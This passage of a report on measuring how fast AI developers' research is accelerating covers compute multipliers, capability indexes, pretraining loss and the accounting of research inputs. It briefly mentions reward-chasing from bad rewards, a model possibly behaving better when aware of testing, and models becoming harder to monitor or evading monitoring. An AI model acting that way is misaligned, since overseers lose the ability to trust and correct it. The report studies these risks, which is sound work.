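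An AI developer would have even less data, since it releases only a few models a year and may keep its best ones for internal use, where they have no market price. The choice between performance and characteristics also matters for AI. A model's size and the computing power used to train it are technical characteristics, like clock speed. A developer that judged its models by these would miss any gains from better algorithms, which are meant to get more performance out of a model of the same size.

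### Compute multipliers

Individual research ideas rarely have a price, but AI developers can express an idea's value in computing power. If a new training method needs one unit of compute to reach a result that took the old method 1.5 units, the new method has a compute multiplier of 1.5. Researchers can use these multipliers to weight ideas by quality instead of only counting experiments or papers.

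Suppose a developer makes two improvements in the first quarter of a year and one in the second.

| Improvement | Quarter | Compute multiplier | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better training schedule | First | 1.05 | 0.07 |
| Cleaner training data | First | 1.10 | 0.14 |
| New model design | Second | 2.00 | 1.00 |

By the count, the first quarter was twice as productive as the second. But its two improvements together make training only 1.05 × 1.10 = 1.155 times as efficient, while the second quarter's new model design doubles the efficiency. Improvements that build on one another multiply, so the developer has to add their logarithms. Adding the multipliers themselves would still rank the first quarter higher, at 1.05 + 1.10 = 2.15 against 2. The last column adds logarithms by expressing each gain in doublings. The first quarter then scores 0.21 and the second scores 1, almost five times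 as much.

This calculation assumes that the multipliers are correct and that each improvement keeps its full value alongside the others. Both assumptions can fail.

Full-size training runs are expensive, so developers test most ideas on small models. A multiplier from a small test applies to the final model only if the method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. The new model design might help small models with something that large ones learn anyway. Its multiplier could be 2 in the test, 1.5 with a hundred times as much compute, and only 1.1 in the final model. If the first quarter's improvements keep their value at full size, that quarter was the better one after all. Conversely, an idea that helps only large models will look worthless in a small test, and the developer may drop it.

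Improvements can also overlap. Suppose half of a developer's training text is useless. One researcher writes a filter that removes it, which halves the compute needed. Another makes the model skip any text it learns nothing from, which also halves the compute. Each method has a multiplier of 2 when tested alone, but together they still give 2, not 4, because they remove the same waste. Whichever method the developer adopts first gets all the credit. Other improvements are worth more together. A faster training setting may make training fail unless the developer also adds a stabilising method, which may achieve nothing by itself.

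Chance is another source of error. Suppose a developer tests 100 ideas that are all worthless, and the measured multipliers scatter around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.03. If the developer adopts every idea that scores at least 1.05, about five will pass by luck, and multiplying their scores will give an apparent gain of at least 28%. If AI agents let the developer test 1,000 worthless ideas, about 48 will pass, and the apparent gain will be at least tenfold. Repeating each successful test would leave only two or three. But a developer that ran more tests without checking them more carefully would seem to be speeding up even if it discovered nothing.

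The developer can avoid most of these problems by comparing whole recipes. It trains some models with last year's methods and others with this year's, at the largest scale its compute allows, and works out how much less compute the new recipe needs for the same result. This captures overlaps and useful combinations, but it uses up experiment compute and doesn't show how much each idea contributed. It also fails when the new recipe produces an ability that the old one could not produce with any amount of compute, because the multiplier has no finite value.

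Outsiders can make a similar comparison with models that developers have released. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used test results to place models on a common scale of capability and estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, developers need only about a sixth as much training compute to match the capability of a model from a year before. The estimate is higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

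This estimate combines the work of many companies and doesn't measure how many ideas were behind it. A sixfold gain could come from 37 improvements of 5% each, or from two doublings and one improvement of 50%. Measuring the pace of progress doesn't require knowing which, but the estimate does depend on the scale used to judge when two models are equally capable.

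## Capability indexes and pretraining loss as measures of output

To compare two training recipes, a developer has to know when two models are equally good. To measure its pace of progress, it also needs a scale that measures how much better one model is than another. AI companies and the researchers who study them mostly use either a capability index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, or pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. In 2026 the two measures produced very different estimates of how much OpenAI had sped up.

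### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

No single benchmark can track AI progress for long. The newsletter Understanding AI follows the scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam from 2020. GPT-3 scored 43.9% that year, GPT-4 86.4% in 2023, GPT-4o 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. Companies then stopped reporting the score. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93%. Judged by MMLU alone, AI progress would seem to have almost stopped in 2023.

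The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this by combining benchmarks of very different difficulty. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, computes it with the method that Ho and colleagues described in "A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks". The method comes from item response theory, which test designers use to compare people who answered different questions. It assumes that

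expected score = σ(α · (*C* − *D*)).

- *C* is the capability of the model.
- *D* is the difficulty of the benchmark. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.
- α (alpha) is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones.
- σ (sigma) is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a share between 0 and 1.

Epoch starts with only the scores, then searches for the values of *C*, *D* and α that together best fit all of them.

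Suppose there are two benchmarks with difficulties of 120 and 140, both with an α of 0.1.

| Model's capability | Score on the easier benchmark | Score on the harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 73% | 27% |
| 140 | 88% | 50% |
| 150 | 95% | 73% |

If a new model is tested only on the harder benchmark and scores 73%, it gets a capability of 150, the same as a model that also scored 95% on the easier one. Old and new models tested on different benchmarks can therefore share a scale, as long as enough models in between were tested on both. Going from 140 to 150 raises a model's score by only 7 percentage points on the easier benchmark, where it is close to the maximum score, but by 23 on the harder one.

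The correction for ceilings is only as accurate as the assumed ceiling. The step from 88.7% to 90.2% on MMLU is a small gain in capability if the highest achievable score is 100%, but it counts almost three times as much if the limit is 93%.

Epoch set the zero point and unit of its index by assigning Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Other models' scores are uncertain, especially those of older models. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 125.8, with a range of 114.6 to 132.7. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months later and scores 4.2 points higher, but the gain would be 15.4 points if GPT-4 belongs at the bottom of its range. A trend line through many models is less sensitive to such errors than a comparison of two, but the errors are largest in the early years, which have to serve as the baseline.

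Anthropic has built its own version of the ECI, called the AECI. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the company's tests of its Mythos Preview model, the AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few results connect the internal benchmarks with the public ones, so AECI and ECI scores are not directly comparable. METR used the AECI to estimate that Anthropic's progress has sped up 1.9-fold, as EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) lists an "OpenAI ECI" among the company's measures of research output, along with lines of code and experiments.

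### The acceleration of 2024

The best score on the ECI began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, according to Epoch AI. Growth in another measure, METR's time horizon, sped up by 40% that October. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* bases the time horizon on how long human experts need for a task. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours, however long the model takes.

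Epoch notes that the acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. AI companies were also putting more work into reinforcement learning, a training stage in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. AI systems could do little research by themselves in early 2024, so the pace can nearly double because people find a better way to train models. A doubling in 2026 therefore does not by itself show that AI caused it.

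The episode could also raise the baseline. If the period just after April 2024 qualifies as the fastest earlier stretch under Anthropic's policy, the threshold for a doubled pace is nearly twice as high as it would be with a baseline from 2022 and 2023.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the result depends on the ECI. Epoch fitted eight types of curve to four measures and checked how well each predicted later data. The ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks had all accelerated. Across these three measures, two straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did about as well on individual measures, so Epoch could not determine a growth rate.

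The fourth measure, based on WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. This benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that companies have not aimed their reinforcement learning at this kind of task. But the data include only about a year of models from before the change, so the analysis could have missed a modest acceleration.

The best score in the industry also does not describe any one developer. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist splits the ECI by company. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024 and took the lead, so for a while the industry's trend was OpenAI's. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. Because neither company has sped up twice, nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's speedup is a delayed version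 of the 2024 reasoning speedup. The industry's trend can steepen merely because a different company takes the lead, so a developer that measured itself against that trend would miss this history.

### Why the size of an acceleration depends on the scale

Suppose a developer's best model scores 100, 110, 120 and 140 in successive years, and that each 10-point gain doubles the length of task a model can finish.

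| Scale | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Gain in year 3 divided by gain in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index points | 100 | 110 | 120 | 140 | 2 |
| Task length in hours | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 6 |
| Doublings of task length | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Every row covers the same models. Measured in points, their gain rose from 10 in the previous year to 20 in the last year, while in hours it rose from 2 to 12. A simple ranking from worst to best would show no acceleration.

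If a model scores *x* on one scale and *f*(*x*) on another, a small gain Δ*x* on the first scale corresponds to a gain of about *f*′(*x*) · Δ*x* on the second. Unless *f* is a straight line, the conversion rate *f*′(*x*) changes as models improve, so the ratio of early gains to late gains differs between the two scales.

The exchange rate cancels out at the moment of a sudden break, because the models have the same ability just before and just after it. At the end of year 2 in the example, the pace doubles whether it is measured in points (from 10 a year to 20) or in hours (from 2.8 a year to 5.5). In practice, pace has to be measured over a period, and averaging over a year or more makes the result depend on the units again. A sharp break is still better evidence of acceleration than a gentle curve, because a smooth change of scale can straighten a gentle curve completely but can't remove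 a sharp break. The break could still be an artifact if the scale itself bends abruptly at that level of ability, perhaps because a faulty benchmark dominates there.

The breaks that nostalgebraist describes pass this check because they came at different ECI scores. OpenAI's came at around 130, between GPT-4o at 128 and o1-preview at 135. Anthropic's models passed through the same range in 2024 without any speedup in their progress, and their break came near 150. If a bend in the scale at 130 had caused OpenAI's break, Anthropic's scores would have shown one there too.

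Economists usually compare growth rates instead of levels. This works for quantities with a true zero, such as the number of transistors on a chip, but the ECI doesn't have one. In the example, the score rises by 9% in the second year and 17% in the third, a ratio of 1.8. Subtracting 90 from every score would change nothing about the models, but the rises would become 50% and 67%, a ratio of 1.3.

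Points on the index already behave somewhat like logarithms. In the example with two benchmarks, every 10 points multiplies a model's odds of success by 2.7, so a fixed gain in points resembles a fixed rate of growth. But this relationship follows from the logistic curve. Another S-shaped curve could fit the scores about as well while spacing the models differently.

Bloom and colleagues chose units in which past progress had been steady, and economists have no deeper justification for their scales. A developer can likewise pick a scale on which progress was steady before AI helped much with research, then calculate how many years the old trend would have taken to produce the latest year's progress.

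In the example, the old trend would have taken two years to get from 120 points to 140, and also two years to get from 4 hours to 16 if task length kept doubling every year. The acceleration is 2 in both units, which is the comparison Anthropic calls for in its footnote on doubling. The choice of scale still matters, because if the old trend were expected to add 2 hours every year instead, it would take six years to get from 4 hours to 16. But past data can help settle which version of the old trend is right, while no data can show that a point is a better unit than an hour.

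A steady scale may still not measure anything a developer cares about. Task length seems closer to measuring how much research AI could take over, but the conversion from ECI points to hours may fail outside the tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths inferred from the ECI with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. The inferred tasks, at a success rate of 80%, were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Years of the old trend are the better unit for judging whether progress has doubled, but they don't measure how much of a researcher's job a model can do.

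### Pachocki's proposal to use pretraining loss

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a scale that needs no exam questions. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and the proposal concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Developers test this skill on text that they have kept out of the training data:

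loss = average of −ln(*p*),

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. If the model gives every correct token a probability of 50%, its loss is 0.69. Perplexity is e^loss, here 2, which means that the model is as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

OpenAI measures pretraining loss on text from its own codebase. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's best public model, and 0.732 for an unreleased model. If the losses use natural logarithms, the typical probability assigned to the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 48% for the unreleased model.

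According to 凤凰网's summary, Pachocki favours loss as a measure because it condenses a broad range of abilities into one number and saturates less easily than benchmarks. It may also be a sign of abilities that nobody has tested for yet, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning, which may bring its own risks. Pachocki wants companies to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

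Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, so by this measure OpenAI's progress became about seven times as fast. The ECI shows no comparable break. If loss and the ECI measured the same ability on two smoothly related scales, a sevenfold break in one would also appear in the other. Different units cannot explain the discrepancy, so either the two scales measure different things or one of the series is wrong.

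The loss figures may be part of the problem. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for this. OpenAI also admits that the test text is a small sample. But the tokenization change came two years before the break, so it could more easily have distorted the baseline than produced the recent fall.

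The steep fall may also be a matter of timing. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of ordinary research at once. If so, the fall shows when OpenAI used its ideas, but is weak evidence of how fast it was finding them. Developers don't train a new base model for every discovery, so pretraining loss can stay flat while research goes well and then drop suddenly.

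METR has suggested a reason why both series could be right. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR note of December 5, which proposes that models differ in how well they use many output tokens. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, while a benchmark may let it write thousands before it answers. A model can therefore get much better at predicting single tokens without improving as much at tasks where it writes many. This is a hypothesis, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its regular reports.

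### Kaplan's reply

On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded by publishing Anthropic's own pretraining losses. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent tool for research, such as forecasting how strong a model will be, but finds three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

The most important limitation of pretraining loss as a measure of output is that it does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. The figures that 凤凰网 takes from Kaplan's post show how much this matters.

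| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Pretraining loss stopped being a good guide to performance, as clock speed did for microprocessors. The three Sonnet models gained about 10 points on the ECI with practically no change in loss. A limit on loss could have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, yet these models are 26 points apart.

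Kaplan also objects that developers could easily manipulate loss. They could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, add other training objectives, or let the format of the test text differ from that of the training data. Any of these can make the loss look worse without weakening the finished model. Customers do not choose models for their loss, so the developer gives up almost nothing. To look weaker on a capability index, by contrast, the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie.

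This argument applies to a developer that wants to seem less advanced than it is. Developers usually want to seem more advanced, and they can raise a benchmark score by training on similar tasks. An index will overstate their acceleration if they do this more than they used to, and understate it if they did it heavily during the baseline period.

Kaplan also expects a limit on pretraining to push companies to use smaller base models with much more reinforcement learning, or to slip ordinary text prediction into the later stage. Kaplan thinks this could be more dangerous, because a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. In an automated audit of four Claude models, the score for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, which has the strongest pretraining of the four. Kaplan acknowledges that this evidence is preliminary, because Fable 5.2 also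 scored highest on test awareness and may have behaved better for that reason.

Still, loss can track a change that a capability index can miss, since OpenAI has found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this and would keep loss as an early warning, but would have companies add a capability index for finished models, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research.

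Losses are harder to compare across companies than within one. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports that each company measures loss on its own code, so only the slopes are comparable, not the levels. Even comparing slopes is imperfect, because a drop of 0.01 may be easy on one codebase and hard on another. It is safer to divide each company's recent slope by its own earlier slope and compare the ratios.

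The choice of text can also affect the ranking of models. Smith, Richardson and Dodge (2023) measured loss separately on 546 kinds of English text and code, since a model that predicts one kind well may not predict others as well. OpenAI's figures come only from its own code, where recent models may have improved more than they have in general.

Lower loss does not always mean more correct answers, either. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a less accurate model can have lower perplexity if it is more confident. Suppose one model answers yes-or-no questions and gives the right answer a probability of 60% every time. It always picks correctly, and its loss is 0.51. Another model gives the right answer a probability of 99% on nine questions out of ten and 30% on the tenth. It gets a tenth of the questions wrong, but its loss is only 0.13.

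### Work that is hard to test and models that nobody outside can test

A capability index covers finished models, but only on tasks that someone has written a test for. METR's older time-horizon tasks came from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and could be scored automatically. METR found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole. By May 2026 the tasks had also become too easy for the best models, and METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

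In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated these tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Models remained weaker at tasks that require judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

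Longer tasks extend the scale, but it is less certain how long they take an expert. METR can pay several experts to spend an afternoon on a task and time them. For work that would take an expert months, it has to rely more on estimates. If those estimates are too high, the newest models' measured horizons will be too long, and recent progress will look faster than it was.

The gap between coding and judgment matters because the 2024 acceleration is clearest in mathematics and programming. Epoch AI notes that companies have targeted these fields, and that automatic checking makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. If progress on easily checked tasks triples while progress on other tasks stays at its previous pace, an index that gives nine-tenths of its weight to easily checked tasks will rise 2.8 times as fast as before, and one that weights the two groups equally will rise twice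 as fast. AI research needs both kinds of work, and nobody knows the right weights.

Public data also leave out unreleased models. METR warns that its published list is not a complete record of the most capable systems. Public and internal models improve at the same pace only if the gap between the best of each stays constant, and that gap can change quickly. In the AECI scores that 凤凰网 reports, Anthropic's internal model from August 2026 was only 1.2 points ahead of Fable 5.1, a public model from the same month. By November, the internal lead over the best public model, Fable 5.2, had grown to 6.9 points. Over those three months, the public series rose by 4.8 points and the internal one by 10.5.

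Three months is too short to establish a trend, and the gap may shrink with the next release. But an outsider with only the public scores would have missed more than half of that gain, which came from models Anthropic was using for its own research.

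## Measuring research inputs when AI does part of the work

Research productivity is a measure of progress divided by research inputs, so an error in the inputs distorts it as much as an error in the output. For chips, the measured fall in research productivity depended heavily on whose spending Bloom and colleagues counted. An AI developer must also decide whether to count the AI systems that do some of the work as inputs. Anthropic's unreleased models, for example, are both a product of its research and an input to it.

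### How statisticians count research inputs

Most national statistical offices follow the OECD's Frascati Manual, which defines research and development as creative and systematic work done to increase the stock of knowledge. The offices ask companies how much they spend on research staff, other running costs, and buildings and equipment. They also ask for the number of research staff in full-time equivalents, so an engineer who spends half the week on research counts as half a person.

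The manual counts the full cost of equipment in the year of purchase. Suppose one developer buys chips for $3 billion and uses them for five years, while a competitor rents identical chips for $800 million a year. The first reports $3 billion in one year and nothing in the next four, and the second reports $800 million every year, even though both have the same chips for their research.

Economists who measure productivity therefore count the services that equipment provides each year, valued at what a year's use costs the owner:

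yearly cost = purchase price × (interest rate + yearly loss of value).

With an interest rate of 10%, a $30,000 chip that loses 30% of its value in a year costs $12,000 to use for that year. The same sum invested in a building that loses 3% a year costs $3,900. A dollar of chips therefore counts about three times as much as a dollar of building, and a developer that shifts its investment from buildings to chips increases its input even if the total value of its assets stays the same.

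Economists usually measure labour input by weighting hours by pay. Suppose a laboratory has 100 junior researchers who earn $200,000 each and 100 senior ones who earn $400,000 each. Hiring 50 more of either raises the headcount by 25%. But juniors receive a third of the total pay, so hiring 50 more of them raises labour input by a third of 50%, or about 17%. Hiring 50 more seniors raises it by about 33%. The method assumes that pay reflects what people contribute, which is doubtful when companies are bidding for a few famous researchers.

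### Dividing by the wrong price

Statisticians also have to convert spending into quantities, and the result depends on which price they divide by. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on research, half on staff and half on compute. Two years later it spends $200 million, split the same way. Over those two years, pay rises by 25%, the price of compute halves, and prices across the economy rise by 6%.

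The developer now has 1.6 times as much labour and four times as much compute. Because each accounts for half of the spending, a standard index combines them as √(1.6 × 4), which gives 2.5 times as much input. Dividing the whole budget by the general price level, a common practice in official figures, gives 1.9. Dividing it by wages, as Bloom and colleagues did to calculate their number of "effective researchers", gives 1.6. If progress became twice as fast over the same two years, research productivity fell by a fifth according to the standard index, but rose by 6% using the general price level and by 25% using wages.

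Dividing research spending by wages is a sensible way to measure inputs when most of the money goes to people. But when most of it buys computation that gets cheaper every year, this method misses much of the growth in inputs and counts it as productivity growth. A price index that misses improvements in chips, as the official one for microprocessors did, causes the same error.

A developer can measure compute without a price index by counting the operations its chips perform. But chips can do more operations per second at lower numerical precision, so switching to lower precision raises the count without a matching increase in useful work.

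### Staff and their time

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), published by GovAI in March, proposes 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has taken over AI research and the consequences. One is the number of researchers by team and seniority, excluding business and legal staff and people who build products on existing models. If a company gets the same research done with fewer people, AI may be doing the rest. Personnel departments already have the data, so the metric costs little to compile, although publishing salaries could attract criticism and cause friction among colleagues.

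Headcount also depends on funding, the job market and strategy, and it may even rise as automation advances. As long as some of the work needs people, AI that speeds up the rest makes those people more valuable, which gives the company a reason to hire more. A growing research staff is therefore weak evidence against automation.

Chan and colleagues also suggest that companies record how researchers divide their time, using software that classifies what is on their screens. Categories would include writing code, designing experiments, attending meetings, instructing AI agents and checking the agents' work. A shift in time from the first three to the last two would be strong evidence of automation. This takes more work than counting researchers, because someone has to build the software and persuade staff to accept it. The records would also miss thinking done away from the computer, and they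 wouldn't distinguish an easy hour from an exhausting one spent checking an agent's code.

Time records are still useful because headcount doesn't show how researchers spend their time. To calculate researcher uplift, a developer has to know what share of the working week before AI went to the tasks that AI has since sped up. It can no longer observe that share if it starts keeping records only after its researchers have adopted agents. OpenAI has begun to include researchers' time allocation in its reports on research acceleration, alongside the use of agents and how that use compares with the cost of human labour.

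### Compute for research

Total spending on compute is easier to find than the part that goes to research. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending grows about threefold a year. But companies also use compute to serve customers, and the share that goes to research can change. If total spending grows fourfold while the research share rises from 40% to 60%, spending on research compute grows sixfold.

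Chan and colleagues want companies to publish this split, with separate figures for each stage of training and for evaluation, experiments, internal use of AI agents and service to customers. If internal use grows faster than customer use, the likely reason is automation rather than company growth. Companies already track their compute closely, so they would mainly need to sort it into categories. They may be unwilling to publish the results, because competitors could learn how much compute they have and how well they use it. Many stopped disclosing even their pretraining compute in 2024. Published shares would also be hard to interpret. For example, running agents more efficiently would shrink the agents' share of compute without reducing the work they do.

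Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) includes a partial split of research compute. According to *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a Korean summary, safety research received 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development in the week from July 13 to July 20. Within the AI-led part of that work, its share was 12%.

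Anthropic calls these figures conservative. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains that the company did not count work that improves both safety and capabilities as safety research, and left out the compute for its safety classifiers, which screen for misuse. Safety research also needs less compute than training a leading model, so its share of compute understates the effort behind it. A productivity figure for capabilities should exclude compute spent only on safety, though removing 6% changes little. A larger uncertainty is whether one week in July was typical, since the shares can change a great deal when a big training run starts or ends.

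Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reports that Anthropic describes compute as "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Outsiders could check how compute is split by rerunning Anthropic's classification on a random sample, if the company published its categories. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, go further and propose that independent auditors verify regular disclosures from every company. They aim to slow AI development by capping the compute for capabilities research, but the same disclosures would supply much of the denominator for a productivity figure.

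Their made-up example of a disclosure shows two problems that remain even when the figures are honest. First, 7% of the compute is idle. A measure based on spending counts idle chips because the company pays for them, but a measure based on operations does not. Second, some of the compute that serves customers also produces training data, so it is partly a research input.

### AI agents as an input or as productivity

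AI agents run on compute but do work that staff used to do, and official statistics have no category for this. Only people count as research personnel, so when an agent takes over an engineer's task, the company's personnel costs fall and its other costs rise, but the statistics don't show that the two changes are connected.

*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that top OpenAI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. At that rate, a researcher would use $5.3 million worth in 230 working days but still count as one person in the headcount. The cost depends on what price OpenAI charges itself for the agents. Running them may cost it far less than customers would pay for the same service. But if it is short of chips and turns customers away, the revenue it gives up is the better measure of cost.

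Chan and colleagues' simplest way to detect the shift from people to machines is the capital share of research spending:

capital share = compute costs for research / all research spending.

Accountants can calculate capital's share of research spending from existing budgets, and using tax definitions of research would help make the figures comparable across companies. The share should rise as AI takes over work from people. It also rises when a company does a bigger training run or when chips become more expensive, so Chan and colleagues suggest considering it alongside how companies divide their compute. Falling prices can lower the share even as AI does more of the work. If agents do twice as much work at a third of the price per task, spending on them falls by a third.

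This leaves open whether a productivity figure should count agents as an input. Suppose a developer keeps its staff and experiment compute constant and adds agents that double the total amount of research work done. Running the agents costs a quarter as much as the staff and experiment compute. For simplicity, suppose also that doubling the research work doubles the pace of progress.

| | Before agents | With agents |
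|---|---|---|
| Effort from staff and experiment compute | 100 | 100 |
| Effort from agents, valued by the work they do | 0 | 100 |
| Effort from agents, valued by what they cost | 0 | 25 |
| Pace of progress (doublings of efficiency a year) | 1.5 | 3 |
| **Pace per 100 units of effort** | | |
| Agents counted by their work | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Agents counted by their cost | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Agents not counted | 1.5 | 3 |

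The acceleration is 2 whichever way the developer counts research inputs. But research productivity is flat if the inputs include the agents' work and doubles if they don't. If ideas had also become harder to find, productivity with the agents' work included would have fallen even as progress sped up.

Counting agents by the work they do is partly circular. To say that they contributed 100 units, the developer must already know how much human effort they replaced, which is close to what it wanted to find out. If it defines their contribution as whatever extra effort would explain the faster progress, measured productivity stays flat by construction. The developer needs independent evidence, such as trials that compare people working with and without agents. Counting agents by cost avoids this problem, but then every fall in the price of running them looks like a rise in research productivity.

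Economists face the same choice when an industry uses its own products, as when chip designers use computers that contain earlier chips. For a single firm that buys these computers, they are an input. But when economists measure the chip and computer industries together, they usually subtract what the industries sell to each other, so better design tools show up as higher productivity for the two combined. Similarly, an AI developer's research department uses agents it helped create. These agents are an input for a single team, but the company's only inputs are the people, chips, electricity and data it gets from outside, so better agents count toward its productivity.

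The right method therefore depends on the question. Someone studying whether ideas are getting harder to find should count agents by their work, because leaving out that growth in effort would hide a decline in research productivity. Someone studying how much progress a company can get from a given supply of people and chips should leave out the agents' work but include the chips they run on, which the company could have used for experiments. For Anthropic's threshold, the choice of method doesn't affect the doubling itself, but it does affect the judgment about what caused it. Listing agents separately in the accounts lets outsiders examine the claim that agents caused the speedup. Otherwise, the agents' contribution is mixed into an unexplained residual with better management, lucky discoveries and measurement errors. A developer that publishes staff, experiment compute and agent use separately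 lets others do the calculation either way.

### A standard list of research tasks

Another approach is to measure how much of the research AI does, rather than how much is spent on it. This requires a list of the tasks involved. For the US economy, economists use O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 occupations and their tasks. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) points out that the database is too coarse for this purpose. For the occupation closest to AI researcher, the first task is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost everything an AI researcher does.

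Epoch AI drew up its own list of more than sixty tasks in six categories. One category, "running things", covers watching training runs for problems, keeping large clusters of chips working, and keeping the service to customers stable. Denain, Kwon and Ho, who wrote the proposal, split a task whenever AI seemed likely to take over its parts at very different times. They were especially careful with tasks that need research taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a new training method, because people disagree about how soon AI will be able to do them.

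They then rated how far current AI automates each task:

- 0: AI adds nothing.
- 1: AI is occasionally convenient but does not change how people do the work.
- 2: AI assists, while a person mostly drives the work and reviews everything.
- 3: AI collaborates by doing large parts under close direction.
- 4: AI leads. It completes most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves.
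- 5: AI works on its own from start to finish, with little or no human involvement.

Epoch AI admits that the ratings are subjective, but a common list would at least let companies report their results in the same terms, and would show which parts of the job a new benchmark score is relevant to.

Anthropic adopted the scale for its R&D Automation Index, another of the September measurements. IT之家 reports that the company drew about 15,000 model development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. It sorted them into a tree with 542 nodes, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings.

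By August, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. So AI took part in nearly all of the work, but people still supervised all of it. Anthropic had earlier reported that Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company adds to its codebase. That figure gives a very different impression because writing code is only part of most tasks.

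Some of the jump from 1% to 26% may come from how the scale is divided into levels. If most tasks were already near the top of level 3 in February, a modest improvement could move many of them to the next level. Claude also judged work that Claude had done, and a model may overestimate or underestimate its own role. According to the Korean summary, an outside check would need a shared method and another company's model or a third party to test the judge. The records probably underrepresent tasks that leave few written traces, such as a conversation that ends a bad project.

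### Why a share of tasks needs weights

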